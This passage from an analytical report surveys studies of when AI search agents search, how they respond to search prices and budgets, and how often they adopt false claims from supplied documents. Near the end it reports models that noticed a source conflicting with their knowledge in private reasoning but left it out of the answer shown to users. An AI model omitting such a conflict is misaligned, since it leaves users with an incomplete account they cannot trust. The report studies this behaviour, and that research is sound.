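| GPT-OSS-120B, user questions | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, short questions | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 (100%) | 0.79 (41%) |

GPT-5.5 searched somewhat too little on entities and more than four times too often on the short questions. GPT-OSS-120B made both errors to a greater degree, searching on half as many entities as would have been best in hindsight and on every short question.

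Forced searching hurt GPT-5.5 most on the short questions. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.57 even though a search would have corrected 11% of its answers, so forced searching must have turned about 19% of its answers from right to wrong. When it could choose whether to search, it searched on nearly half the questions and still scored 0.66. It must therefore have avoided most of the harmful searches, or made as many helpful searches as harmful ones. Its extra searches added expense and delay but did not lower its overall accuracy.

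Some of the damage from forced searching may come from the test itself. One question is who China's richest billionaire is, and the answer can change within a month. A model that looked up the current answer could lose the point if the reference answer was older. Under the marking instructions, an answer also fails if it hedges or offers several possibilities, and a model may be more likely to do either after reading five conflicting results.

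The hindsight scores also set too high a standard. GPT-5.5 ran with a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so some of the differences between searching and not searching are due to chance. If search made no difference and each attempt had an independent 85% chance of being right, choosing the better of the two afterwards would give a score of nearly 98%, and search would appear to have helped on about 13% of the questions. Wu and colleagues present the hindsight score as an upper bound that no real agent could be expected to reach. The small difference between 32% and 39% on entities may not reflect a real error, but the difference between 49% and 11% is much harder to attribute to these problems with the scores.

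Forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search once improved some responses and worsened others. Wu and colleagues sorted its 500 entity responses into low, middle and high accuracy. Search moved 154 (31%) to a higher group and 56 (11%) to a lower one, and left 290 (58%) where they were. Most of the responses that got worse had been in the high group without search. Search lowered 48 of those 150, compared with 8 of the other 350.

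"Sky Blue" was one of the entities that GPT-OSS-120B described less accurately with search. Without search, the model described the colour, which the user most likely meant, and made no factual errors. With search, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and an American women's team. It then wrote about the clubs, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

When the researchers repeated the entity test with Perplexity's search service, GPT-OSS-120B searched 144 times, which helped in 79 cases and made no difference or did harm in the other 65. It also declined to search in 94 cases where a search would have helped. Almost half its searches were therefore unnecessary, and it missed more than half of its chances to improve an answer by searching. A developer who looked only at the unnecessary searches would tell the model to search less, which would probably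 lower its scores.

These experiments leave out much of what a search agent does. The tool returned only titles, short extracts and addresses, and the model did not open pages or try a second query. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how well models choose when to start searching, but not when to stop.

### Hard questions

Liu and colleagues studied when agents stop searching, using questions that nearly always require a search. Their main test, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.3% of them without tools. The researchers gave it a search tool and a tool for opening pages, and let it use each up to 100 times per question.

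Gemini made an average of 14 searches per question and opened between one and two pages. It answered 12.6% of the questions correctly and made more than 50 searches on only 0.8% of them. According to Liu and colleagues, it usually stopped after judging its answer good enough or failing to generate new ideas, and it had no information about how much of its allowance was left.

The researchers then displayed the used and remaining budget after every result, with instructions to send several varied queries while most of the budget remained and to narrow the search as it ran down.

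| Set-up | Searches allowed | Searches made | Pages opened | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Ordinary agent | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Ordinary agent | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With budget display | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| With planning and checking | 100 | 87.3 | 13.6 | 24.6% | $1.10 |

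With a limit of ten searches, the agent that could see its budget did as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and made 40% fewer searches. Compared with the ordinary agent limited to ten, it searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages. Seeing the budget seems to have helped it use a small allowance better. With a limit of 100, seeing the budget raised Gemini's accuracy to 14.6% and that of two other models by one to two points.

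Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's awareness of its search budget. Examples from their logs support this, since the agent writes that it has plenty of searches left before it broadens its queries. But its instructions told it to do this, and a model given the same advice without the running count might also have improved. The experiment shows that combining the advice with the count works, but not how much of the improvement comes from the count.

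The last row of the table is the clearest sign that the ordinary agent searched too little. The agent in that row keeps a written plan and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues or tries another approach, and starts again if any budget is left. It made six times as many searches as the ordinary agent and answered almost twice as many questions correctly. Planning and checking contributed to that gain, but a version that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check got 18.7% right, six percentage points less than the version that kept searching.

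The full version cost a dollar more per question than the ordinary agent and answered 12% more of the questions correctly, so each additional correct answer cost about $8.30. Under the stopping rule, that is just worthwhile for an answer worth $10 but not for one worth $5. Liu and colleagues counted a tenth of a cent for each search or page, so search accounted for only about 10 cents of the $1.10, and tokens accounted for the rest.

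The results for o4-mini and Gemini are compatible because the models were tested on very different questions. Many of Xie and colleagues' questions were either easy or impossible, so three searches were plenty. BrowseComp has no impossible questions and few easy ones, and an agent that gives up after 14 searches will usually miss the answer. In real use, an agent doesn't know which kind of question it has. If it has found nothing after ten searches, the answer may be well hidden or may not exist, and the search results may look much the same either way.

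### Compulsion or misjudgement

Some agents have searched compulsively. In June 2025, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a product where a lead agent hands parts of a question to other agents. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, early versions started 50 of these helpers for simple queries and kept "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources". ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that some agents also kept searching after they had found enough. Anthropic's engineers dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the agents' prompts. Their account is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but it describes early versions and gives no rates, so it is little help in judging how common the behaviour is.

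Wu and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, which searched for all 500 entities. They also gave the models a calculator, and Llama's use of it was close to compulsive. It used the calculator on 97% of a set of difficult arithmetic problems, even though its score fell from 18% to 2% when it had to use it. GPT-5.5 used the calculator less, on 66% of multiplication problems, though it got 99% of them right without it. A careful person might do the same with a tool that is free and almost never wrong.

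Most of the other models misjudge when to search, sometimes searching too much and sometimes too little, rather than searching compulsively. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never searched for an entity, although in hindsight a search would have been the better choice for half of them. GPT-OSS-120B missed more useful searches than it made, and Gemini left most of its allowance unused on questions it was getting wrong.

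In Xie and colleagues' test, a short warning that a question might have no answer cut the cost of a correct response by a quarter, and by more than half for GPT-4o-mini. Such a large effect from a sentence or two of advice is further evidence that the models they tested don't search compulsively.

Models may contain some of the information needed to make better decisions about when to search. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model could answer a question well without help. In most cases, the program's predictions were more accurate than the model's self-assessments. Letting the program decide when to search raised the Mistral model's score on entities from 0.70 to 0.79, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.72 to 0.76.

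But on users' questions, the same method lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50. The program had the model search for 68% of those questions, and searching tended to worsen its answers to them. Wu and colleagues were much less successful at predicting whether a search would improve the answer. Telling the models what each search cost did not reliably improve their choices either.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models search less because they know more. On the short factual questions, GPT-5.5 knew far more of the answers than GPT-OSS-120B and searched half as often. Zeng and colleagues found that models used tools about as often when they knew more, though mainly on mathematics. The GPT comparison can't settle the question because it covers only two models, which were trained differently. GPT-5.5 is also the newest model in any of these experiments. Claude Fable 5.2 and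 GPT-6 Astra are newer, and their developers may have changed how readily these models search.

For the models in these experiments, a single search limit would be a poor way to prevent unnecessary searches. A limit of three did not lower o4-mini's score on a mixture of easy and impossible questions. On BrowseComp, a limit of ten lowered the ordinary Gemini agent's score by about two points from the thirteen it could otherwise reach. An operator who knows what users tend to ask can set the limit accordingly. Otherwise, the operator would probably do better to tell the agent that some questions have no answer, show it how much of its budget is left, and allow more searches when it has a promising lead.

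## Whether agents respond to the price of a search

A model doesn't pay for the searches it requests, so a lower fee can change its choices only indirectly. The operator can state the price in the instructions, a developer can subtract a penalty for searching from the reward during training, or the harness can block further searches once a budget runs out. When Brave quotes an agent a price before a search, the quote works like an instruction because it reaches the model as text in its context.

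### Prices in the instructions

Wu and colleagues had each model describe the 500 entities from the earlier test, one after another, with a total search budget of $10,000. Before each question, the prompt included the price of a search, the number of questions already answered and the number of searches made so far. One version also included the number of searches the model could still afford, while the other left the model to work that out.

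The prices were far higher than any real fee:

searches allowed = $10,000 ÷ price per search

At $20 a search, the budget covered one search per question. At $100 it covered 100 searches, and at $2,000 only five. The experiment therefore tested how models ration a scarce number of searches. At Ceramic's actual fee, the same budget would buy 40 million searches, so the price would give a model no reason to limit them.

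Most of the models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Google's Gemma3-27B and a second Qwen3 model often overspent even at prices above $50, when they could afford fewer than 200 searches. Meta's Llama3.2-3B and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model barely responded to the price. When the prompt didn't include the number of searches they could afford, all the models failed to control their spending.

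The missing calculation takes only one multiplication, one subtraction and one division, so the models probably didn't attempt it. The prompt may have made them less likely to try, because its reply format put the yes-or-no decision before the justification.

The models also chose poorly which questions to search. Wu and colleagues kept only as many of a model's searches as the budget allowed, starting with the earliest, and compared the questions those searches covered with the ones where searching helped most in hindsight. The two sets matched poorly, and the match got worse as the budget grew. Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because a model that gets questions one at a time can't compare them with later ones that might be a better use of the budget. But stating the price also slightly reduced the benefit that most models got from searching, which is harder to explain this way.

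Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tried vaguer instructions. They wrote 2,700 test tasks, each with a suitable tool. Without the tool, a model can nearly always do the easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France, but almost never the hard ones, such as looking up a fact about an invented place. Under ordinary instructions, six open models from the Qwen and Llama families made between one and two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

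The table shows how much each approach changed the average number of calls per task and the accuracy in percentage points. The method in the last row reads the model's internal activity.

| Approach | Calls, easy tasks | Accuracy, easy tasks | Calls, hard tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| Tools are "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
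| Do not use tools | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 |
| Internal signal of need | −0.66 | −1.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 |

The mild instruction had almost no effect. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls, including many that the models needed. For each call saved, accuracy fell by about 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones.

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the six, was an exception. When told that tools were expensive, it made fewer calls at every level of difficulty, but its accuracy barely fell on hard tasks and rose by two points on medium ones. More capable models may therefore respond sensibly to a word like "expensive", though the evidence is weak because it comes from only one model.

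Asking the models to first reason about whether they needed a tool helped some of the Qwen models on easy tasks. But it reduced the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't call it.

Models with stronger reasoning may overspend less but become too cautious. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents priced tools and a strict budget, and reported the cost after every call. Strong models often went over budget because they kept retrying failed calls. More advanced reasoning models stayed within budget more often, but they held back so much that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

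### What a model's internal activity reveals

Sun and colleagues suspected that models had the information to decide well but did not use it. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and noted which ones it failed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict those failures from the model's internal activity just before it began to reply.

The classifier's score measures how reliably it ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On new tasks, it scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. It did well even for the Llama models that had failed when asked to reason in words about whether they needed a tool.

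To use the prediction, the researchers wrote the first sentence of the model's reply, stating either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. On Search-o1, a benchmark for agents that search, it cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

The signal is much weaker for ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues trained a similar program, which scored 0.55 to 0.80 on the entities and 0.54 to 0.67 on real users' questions. Sun and colleagues' tasks probably made prediction easier because they contrasted famous facts with invented ones that no model could know, while many real questions fall somewhere in between.

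Even a weak signal can help when searches are scarce. Wu and colleagues allowed 200 searches for the 500 entities and used them on the questions that the program predicted needed them most. Compared with letting the model choose, this raised five models' scores by 0.02 to 0.05 and left GPT-OSS-120B's unchanged. With only 100 searches, the gains were smaller and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse.

Both methods need access to the model's internal activity. An operator who uses Claude or GPT through the developer's servers doesn't have that access, so the developer would have to offer the prediction as a service.

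### Rewards in training

Zeng and colleagues state the condition under which a trained model should use a tool:

increase in the chance of a correct answer × reward for a correct answer > weight on cost × extra cost of using the tool

If training rewards only correct answers, the cost of a search doesn't affect the reward. A search then increases the expected reward even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one in 10,000.

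Their experiments fit this account. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, which runs code, and allowed up to 16 calls per problem. When they rewarded only correct answers, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8.

They then continued training with a different reward. A wrong answer still earned −1, but a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call. The deduction was at most 0.8, for sixteen calls, so a correct answer always earned more than a wrong one. Across three tests, the average number of calls fell by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On school-level problems, the smaller model's average fell from 2.2 calls to 0.3, and it was just as accurate.

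Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. The smaller model lost four points on one of the two competition-level tests, which may be noise. These results may not apply to search, because the problems were all mathematical and a Python interpreter runs exactly the code it receives, while a search can return irrelevant or false pages.

The closest equivalent for search comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the models were rewarded only for correct answers, about half of their searches eventually came after they had already found enough evidence. Adding a penalty for only the unnecessary searches cut the smaller model's average from about two searches per question to fewer than one. Its answer quality fell slightly and then held steady.

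After training, the larger model reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, while the most accurate rival method reached 49.8% with 2.19. The larger model still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered unaided, compared with 100% for the rival. So the mathematics result seems to extend to searching an encyclopedia, where an agent can make about half as many searches with little loss of accuracy. The live web is a harder test because its pages vary more in quality.

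A fixed penalty per call worked for Zeng and colleagues but made Tang and colleagues' training collapse around step 250. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Zeng and colleagues added their penalty to models that had already learned to use the tool. Even with Tang and colleagues' selective penalty, the smaller model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8% when they applied the penalty from the start.

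The effect of a search penalty also depends on whether it applies to wrong answers. Suppose two attempts at a hard question both fail, one after a single search and the other after five. If every search carries a penalty, training favours the first attempt, and the model learns to give up early on the questions where it most needs to search. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by penalising searches only when the answer was correct.

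Other developers have designed similar rewards. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra search calls only on questions the model can answer unaided. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent give a provisional answer after every search to show where it could have stopped, and penalises the searches after that point.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which covers questions about images, shows how much the details of the reward matter. With one version, the agent searched almost every time, whether or not that helped. The final version reduced searching from 80.5% to 74.7% of questions on a simpler test and raised it from 71.4% to 94% on a harder one.

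Training can also deliberately encourage more searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a training bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, as long as the answer earns some credit. It does this because an agent using keyword search may have to try many phrasings before it finds the right page. An agent trained this way and one trained by Tang and colleagues would run very different numbers of searches at the same fee.

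### When checking until certain is rational

An agent searches too much at a given price if it searches more than a rational agent would. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this with a variant of a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several closed boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check a box first. Each check multiplies the value of the prize by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a factor close to 1 means that a check reduces the prize only slightly.

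Suppose there are two boxes and the agent is 80% sure of the left one. If it commits now, it can expect 0.8. If it checks the left box, it will know where the prize is, and its reward will equal the discount factor. It should therefore commit if the factor is 0.7 and check if the factor is 0.95. The rule is:

commit when confidence > discount factor

If checking is free, the factor is 1. No confidence short of certainty exceeds that, so the agent should check until it is certain.

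Ding and colleagues give the same rule for any number of boxes, but with three or more it sometimes recommends a check that isn't worth making. For example, if three boxes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the discount factor is 0.55, committing to the first box is worth 0.5. Checking that box first lets the agent pick correctly if the prize is in either of the first two, which is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. The agent should therefore commit, but the rule recommends a check because the agent's confidence is below the discount factor. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about free checks, because checking until certain is still the best policy when the factor is 1.

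The rule gives a rough idea of what a lower search fee should do. If one search would settle a question, the discount factor is about

1 − (cost of the search ÷ value of a correct answer)

Suppose an agent running on GPT-6 Luna reads 5,000 tokens of search results, which costs 0.05 cents, and a correct answer is worth 10 cents. With Exa's standard search, the agent should search unless it is at least 92.5% confident in its answer. With Ceramic, the threshold rises to 99.25%. If the agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and the answer is worth $10, switching from Exa to Ceramic raises the threshold only from 99.5% to 99.6%. The cheaper search would therefore lead a rational agent to search noticeably more if it ran on a cheap model and handled low-value questions, but hardly more if it ran on an expensive model and handled valuable ones.

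Models can follow such a rule when they have the probabilities it requires. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason before it replies, 100 puzzles with three boxes. It followed the rule in 94% of the puzzles when it had the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. The 23% is unsurprising, since nobody could apply the rule without the probabilities.

They then gave the model 1,000 questions about obscure facts and let it search once per question. The discount factor varied between 0.1 and 0.65, which made a search very expensive. In this task, searching is worthwhile when

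chance of being right after a search × discount factor ≥ chance of being right without one

With reasoning off, the model searched on 97.7% of the questions, regardless of the cost of a search. With reasoning on, it searched on 61.4% and responded weakly to the cost. It responded much better when the prompt also included an estimate of its chance of knowing the answer, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

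The researchers first had to correct the model's estimate, because its stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average. It answered only about 23% of the questions correctly without a search, so most of that error must have been overconfidence. Zeng and colleagues instead attribute needless calls to models underestimating what they know. Both can be true, because a model's statements about its knowledge don't reliably predict whether it will search. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

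Training didn't make the model more responsive to cost either. In a third task, the model had to write code to read a file in an unknown format and could test its assumptions first. Ding and colleagues stated the cost of a test and of running the code, and included both in the training reward. The trained model made fewer tests on average, but it always tested before running any code, regardless of the relative costs. It adjusted to the costs only when the prompt also included estimates of the likely format.

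### When a check can mislead

In the puzzle, opening a box always reveals the truth, but a web page can be wrong. A free search has a discount factor of 1 in the formula for factual questions, so searching is worthwhile only if the model is at least as likely to be right after the search as before it. On Ding and colleagues' questions, the model was right 57.8% of the time when it always searched. If searching gave a 57.8% chance of being right on every question, a model with 80% confidence in an answer should give it without searching, even if the search were free.

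Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer, there is only one plausible alternative, and the pages it finds are right 80% of the time. If it always adopts the page's answer, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A careful agent would do better. When a page disagrees with it, there are two possibilities:

- the agent is right and the page is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- the agent is wrong and the page is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

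The agent's answer is still right in 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, of these cases, so the agent should keep it. A free check does harm only if the agent gives the page too much weight. In this example, the check doesn't help a careful agent.

Checking more pages helps only if their errors are independent. If each page is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent pages would be right about 94% of the time. If all five copied the same source, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, but an agent that assumed they were independent would be as confident as if they were.

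In the puzzle, one box also always contains a prize, while some questions have no answer. If each search on such a question has a 5% chance of turning up something the agent wrongly accepts, there is a 64% chance that it will accept a false answer within 20 searches. An agent that keeps searching until it is sure will eventually accept one, though a higher fee would make it stop sooner.

### Ways to limit searching

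A hard limit in the harness is the only sure way to cap the bill. It doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it cuts off useful and useless searches alike.

Liu, Tian and colleagues built a more selective version. Before each call, their harness predicts the rest of the agent's plan and estimates its cost. It divides the price of each call by the chance that the call will succeed, because agents tend to retry until they get what they need. A one-cent search with a 25% chance of success therefore counts as four cents. If the plan is too expensive for the remaining budget, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted plan. Agents using this harness stayed within budget and solved substantially more tasks than with the alternatives the team tried. The method makes most sense for expensive services, because predicting the plan could easily cost more than a search priced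 at a fortieth of a cent.

A harness can also limit which tools the agent gets. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ranks the available tools by relevance and adds the next one only if its expected benefit justifies its cost. In a simulated retail service, the method cut the number of information tools from 7 to 4.4 with about the same success. An operator could use it to withhold web search from tasks that don't need it, but it can't determine when an agent should stop searching.

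Showing an agent its budget works better when the budget is also enforced. Seeing how many searches remained helped Liu, Wang and colleagues' Gemini agent, but its harness also enforced the limit, and its instructions explained how to use the count. Wu and colleagues did not enforce the budget while the models were searching, and most of the models exceeded it.

| Method | Who can apply it | Does it cap spending? | Does it spare useful searches? | Does it follow a change in price? |
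|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Operator | Yes | No | Only if the operator resets it |
| Stated price or visible budget | Operator | No | Poorly in most models tested | Partly |
| Internal signal of need | Whoever runs the model | Only with a hard limit | Often, but less well on users' questions | Only if someone adjusts the threshold |
| Trained restraint | Developer | No | Mostly, in tests on Wikipedia | Not until retraining |

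Training a model to search sparingly seems the most promising way to prevent needless searches, because it can teach the model to treat easy and hard questions differently. But it fixes the cost of a search at the time of training. Liu, Tian and colleagues make a similar objection to teaching budgets through training, since prices and service quality keep changing. If a search company cut its fee by 90%, the model would still search just as sparingly.

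Most operators can't retrain the model, so they would do best to set a hard limit and show the agent how much of it remains, rather than only telling it that searches are expensive. A lower fee would most likely increase searching by leading operators to raise that limit, provided the agent had been reaching it. Liu, Wang and colleagues' ordinary Gemini agent searched hardly more with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 30, so even free searches would have made little difference above a limit of 30.

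## Whether agents trust sources over their own knowledge

An agent that relies on sources may be looking up facts it already knows, giving up a correct answer because a page contradicts it, or copying a page's conclusion instead of working out the answer itself.

Looking up a known fact can be a sensible precaution, as when a pharmacist checks a familiar dose. It is a fault only when the likely benefit is too small to justify the search.

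When an agent gives up a correct answer for a source's wrong one, the result is always worse, but the agent may still have judged well. If it is 60% sure of its answer and the source is right 90% of the time, it should usually follow the source, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer by doing so. The agent is at fault when its own answer was more likely to be right than the source's.

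Users often want an agent to copy a web page's conclusion. Copying is a problem if the page's reasoning is wrong or doesn't fit the user's case, or if the user believes the agent checked the conclusion independently. It also invalidates any test of what the agent can work out by itself.

### Pages that change the question

In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B received an open-ended prompt about "Sky Blue" that didn't mention a colour. After a forced search, it described football clubs such as Coventry City instead of the colour, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58. Because the prompt allowed either reading, the change doesn't necessarily show that the model abandoned its own knowledge.

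The search results changed how the model interpreted the question, but did not contradict what it knew about the colour. The model also seems to have supplied some of the errors itself. It wrote that Coventry City joined the Football League in 1898, but the club took its present name that year and joined the league in 1919. It also reversed the order of the stadium's two names. Neither claim appears in the search results that Wu and colleagues print. The search had moved the model's answer from the colour, which is hard to get wrong, to the club, which the model knew less well.

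The two scores don't measure how useful the answers were. A football fan would probably prefer the second. Specific claims about dates and stadiums are also more likely to fail a check than general ones about a calming shade of blue, and the checking model had to mark any claim it was unsure about as false.

Search can make a good answer worse in other ways. When GPT-OSS-120B's unaided description was already fully complete, forcing a search made it less complete in 11% of cases. When the description was already fully relevant, forcing a search made it less relevant in 9%. These losses are small, and a second model judged them, but search could not have improved descriptions that already had the top score.

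Xie and colleagues give several examples in which search results similarly changed the question. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied without search that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and said that they eat small rodents. It had reversed the question into one the pages could answer. When a small Llama model was given the question "Who was playing when the shooting started?" without search, it asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it answered about a 2004 attack at a nightclub in Ohio and named the band on stage.

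One of Xie and colleagues' examples is less convincing. When asked where the Star of Bethlehem is, GPT-4o-mini used search to find the silver star in the Church of the Nativity. They count this as a failure to abstain, but some users would consider it a good answer.

### The balance of evidence

If an agent tends to answer whatever question its pages can answer, it should abstain more often when the pages indicate that there is no answer. Xie and colleagues tested this on the unanswerable questions for which six models had searched. They used a judging model to label each retrieved document "negative" if it indicated that the question had no answer or was flawed, then grouped the questions by their balance of negative and other documents.

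| Negative documents among those retrieved | Abstention rate, range across models | Abstention rate, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–20% | 17% |
| Some, but no more than half | 36–57% | 50% |
| More than half | 72–84% | 76% |
| All | 89–99% | 92% |

In the original table, the columns labelled "Acc." contain the abstention rates. The caption defines the "Evid." columns as the share of questions in each group, but that can't be right, because each model's four figures add up to about 200%. The figures are close to 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which fits the share of negative documents when each search returns three documents.

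The other documents, which Xie and colleagues call "positive" and describe as supporting an answer, can include irrelevant pages, because the judge only had to decide whether a document signalled that the question should go unanswered. The lowest rate, 16–20%, therefore applies when no document gave that signal, whether or not any supported an answer.

Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative. This is unsurprising, since few people write pages explaining obvious facts, such as that tigers don't lay eggs. If each of three documents independently had that chance of being negative, 47% to 66% of searches would return no negative documents, and the model would get no warning.

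The results don't prove that the warnings caused the abstentions, because the researchers grouped the questions by what the models happened to find. A famous false premise may be more likely to have pages debunking it, and also easier for a model to reject without them. When the researchers added artificial warnings to the index, abstention rose only slightly. The pattern still suggests that finding no warning makes models more likely to answer.

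### Pages that contradict a correct answer

Researchers can directly test whether a model defers to a source by giving it a false statement about something it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered a question without help, then answered it again after reading a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer, such as the name of another director.

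The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence and question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| The same, plus a reminder of its earlier answer (only questions it had got right) | 93.2% | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| False sentence after it had answered in the same conversation | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
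| The same, well-known subjects only | 71.7% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| False sentence and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

The top row overstates how often the models abandoned a correct answer, because it includes questions they had already got wrong. Without help, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, Claude 52% and Gemini 46%. The second row counts only the questions each model had answered correctly, and the rates are still above 90%.

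The models hadn't lost their knowledge. In a smaller test of 100 questions (bottom row), they mostly ignored the false sentence when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use what they knew. The prompts in the top row didn't make clear whether the user wanted the truth or an answer based on the sentence. A person who read "The director of this film is X. Who directed this film?" might well answer X, as in a reading test.

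Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Search results usually come with an address, a date and some surrounding text, so an agent has more to judge them by than it would a bare sentence. The rates are therefore better evidence of a default preference for supplied text than of how often an agent will believe a false web page.

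Telling a model to ignore a passage may also work less well when the passage is longer and more plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and ignore the accompanying passage. The model kept its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it.

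In the paper's example, a model's own answer may be that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage attributing the grooves to Mars's gravity is plausible, unlike one attributing them to a dance party. The questions had more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer was disobeying its instructions but was not necessarily wrong. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the pattern.

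Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that models don't always defer to a source. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one it agreed with. Under a similar instruction, the models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the false sentence in essentially every case. The two experiments used different models and very different texts, so neither result shows a fixed rate at which models trust sources.

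*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that is closer to reading a search result. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model expanded one of the wrong options into a short encyclopedia-style article with references. The five models read the article and had to justify their choice of answer in a few sentences.

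On most question sets, the majority of answers followed the false article. The exception was a set with openly counterfactual claims, which the models resisted more. The models followed the article most often, and mentioned the conflict least, on psychology questions.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than Gemini and the two models that anyone can download. But in Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted the single false sentence more often than the open model Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted it about 85% of the time. Asking for a justification or supplying a full article may change which models resist, but the tests also used different model versions. None of these experiments tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the price comparison.

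### Passing false claims on to the reader

A user could recover from some of these errors if the agent mentioned that the source contradicted what it knew. In the multiple-choice test by Luo, Rath and colleagues, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models noted it substantially more often in their private reasoning than in the justification the user would see, so they sometimes noticed a problem and left it out of the answer.

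Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when it mentioned the conflict. This may be because a model that is more confident in its answer is more likely both to keep it and to mention the conflict, so asking models to mention conflicts might not make them more accurate. Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes mentioned the conflict and still gave the false answer.

The researchers then built office tasks around the false articles. In one case, a young man with a stab wound has blood pressing on his heart, and doctors should drain it from around the heart. The false document recommended draining the chest cavity instead. The user asked the model either to add the document to personal study notes or to use it in an emergency department's treatment protocol.

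Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes requests than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than the others. Either response can protect the user. In a sample of 74 refusals, only 9 came with no output, and some included a corrected draft. The other three models wrote the protocol about as often as they wrote the study notes.

The models caught crude errors much more often than subtle ones. Luo, Rath and colleagues had the five models rate how plausible each document was. As the rating rose from lowest to highest, the share of responses that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Readers are also least likely to catch the most plausible false claims.

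These results may overstate how often an agent would repeat a false claim it found online. The user had supplied the document and asked for help with it, which suggests the user trusted it. An agent that finds a page itself has no such sign of the user's trust, and it can look for other pages. But the user of a search agent may never see the page, and so is less likely to notice its errors.

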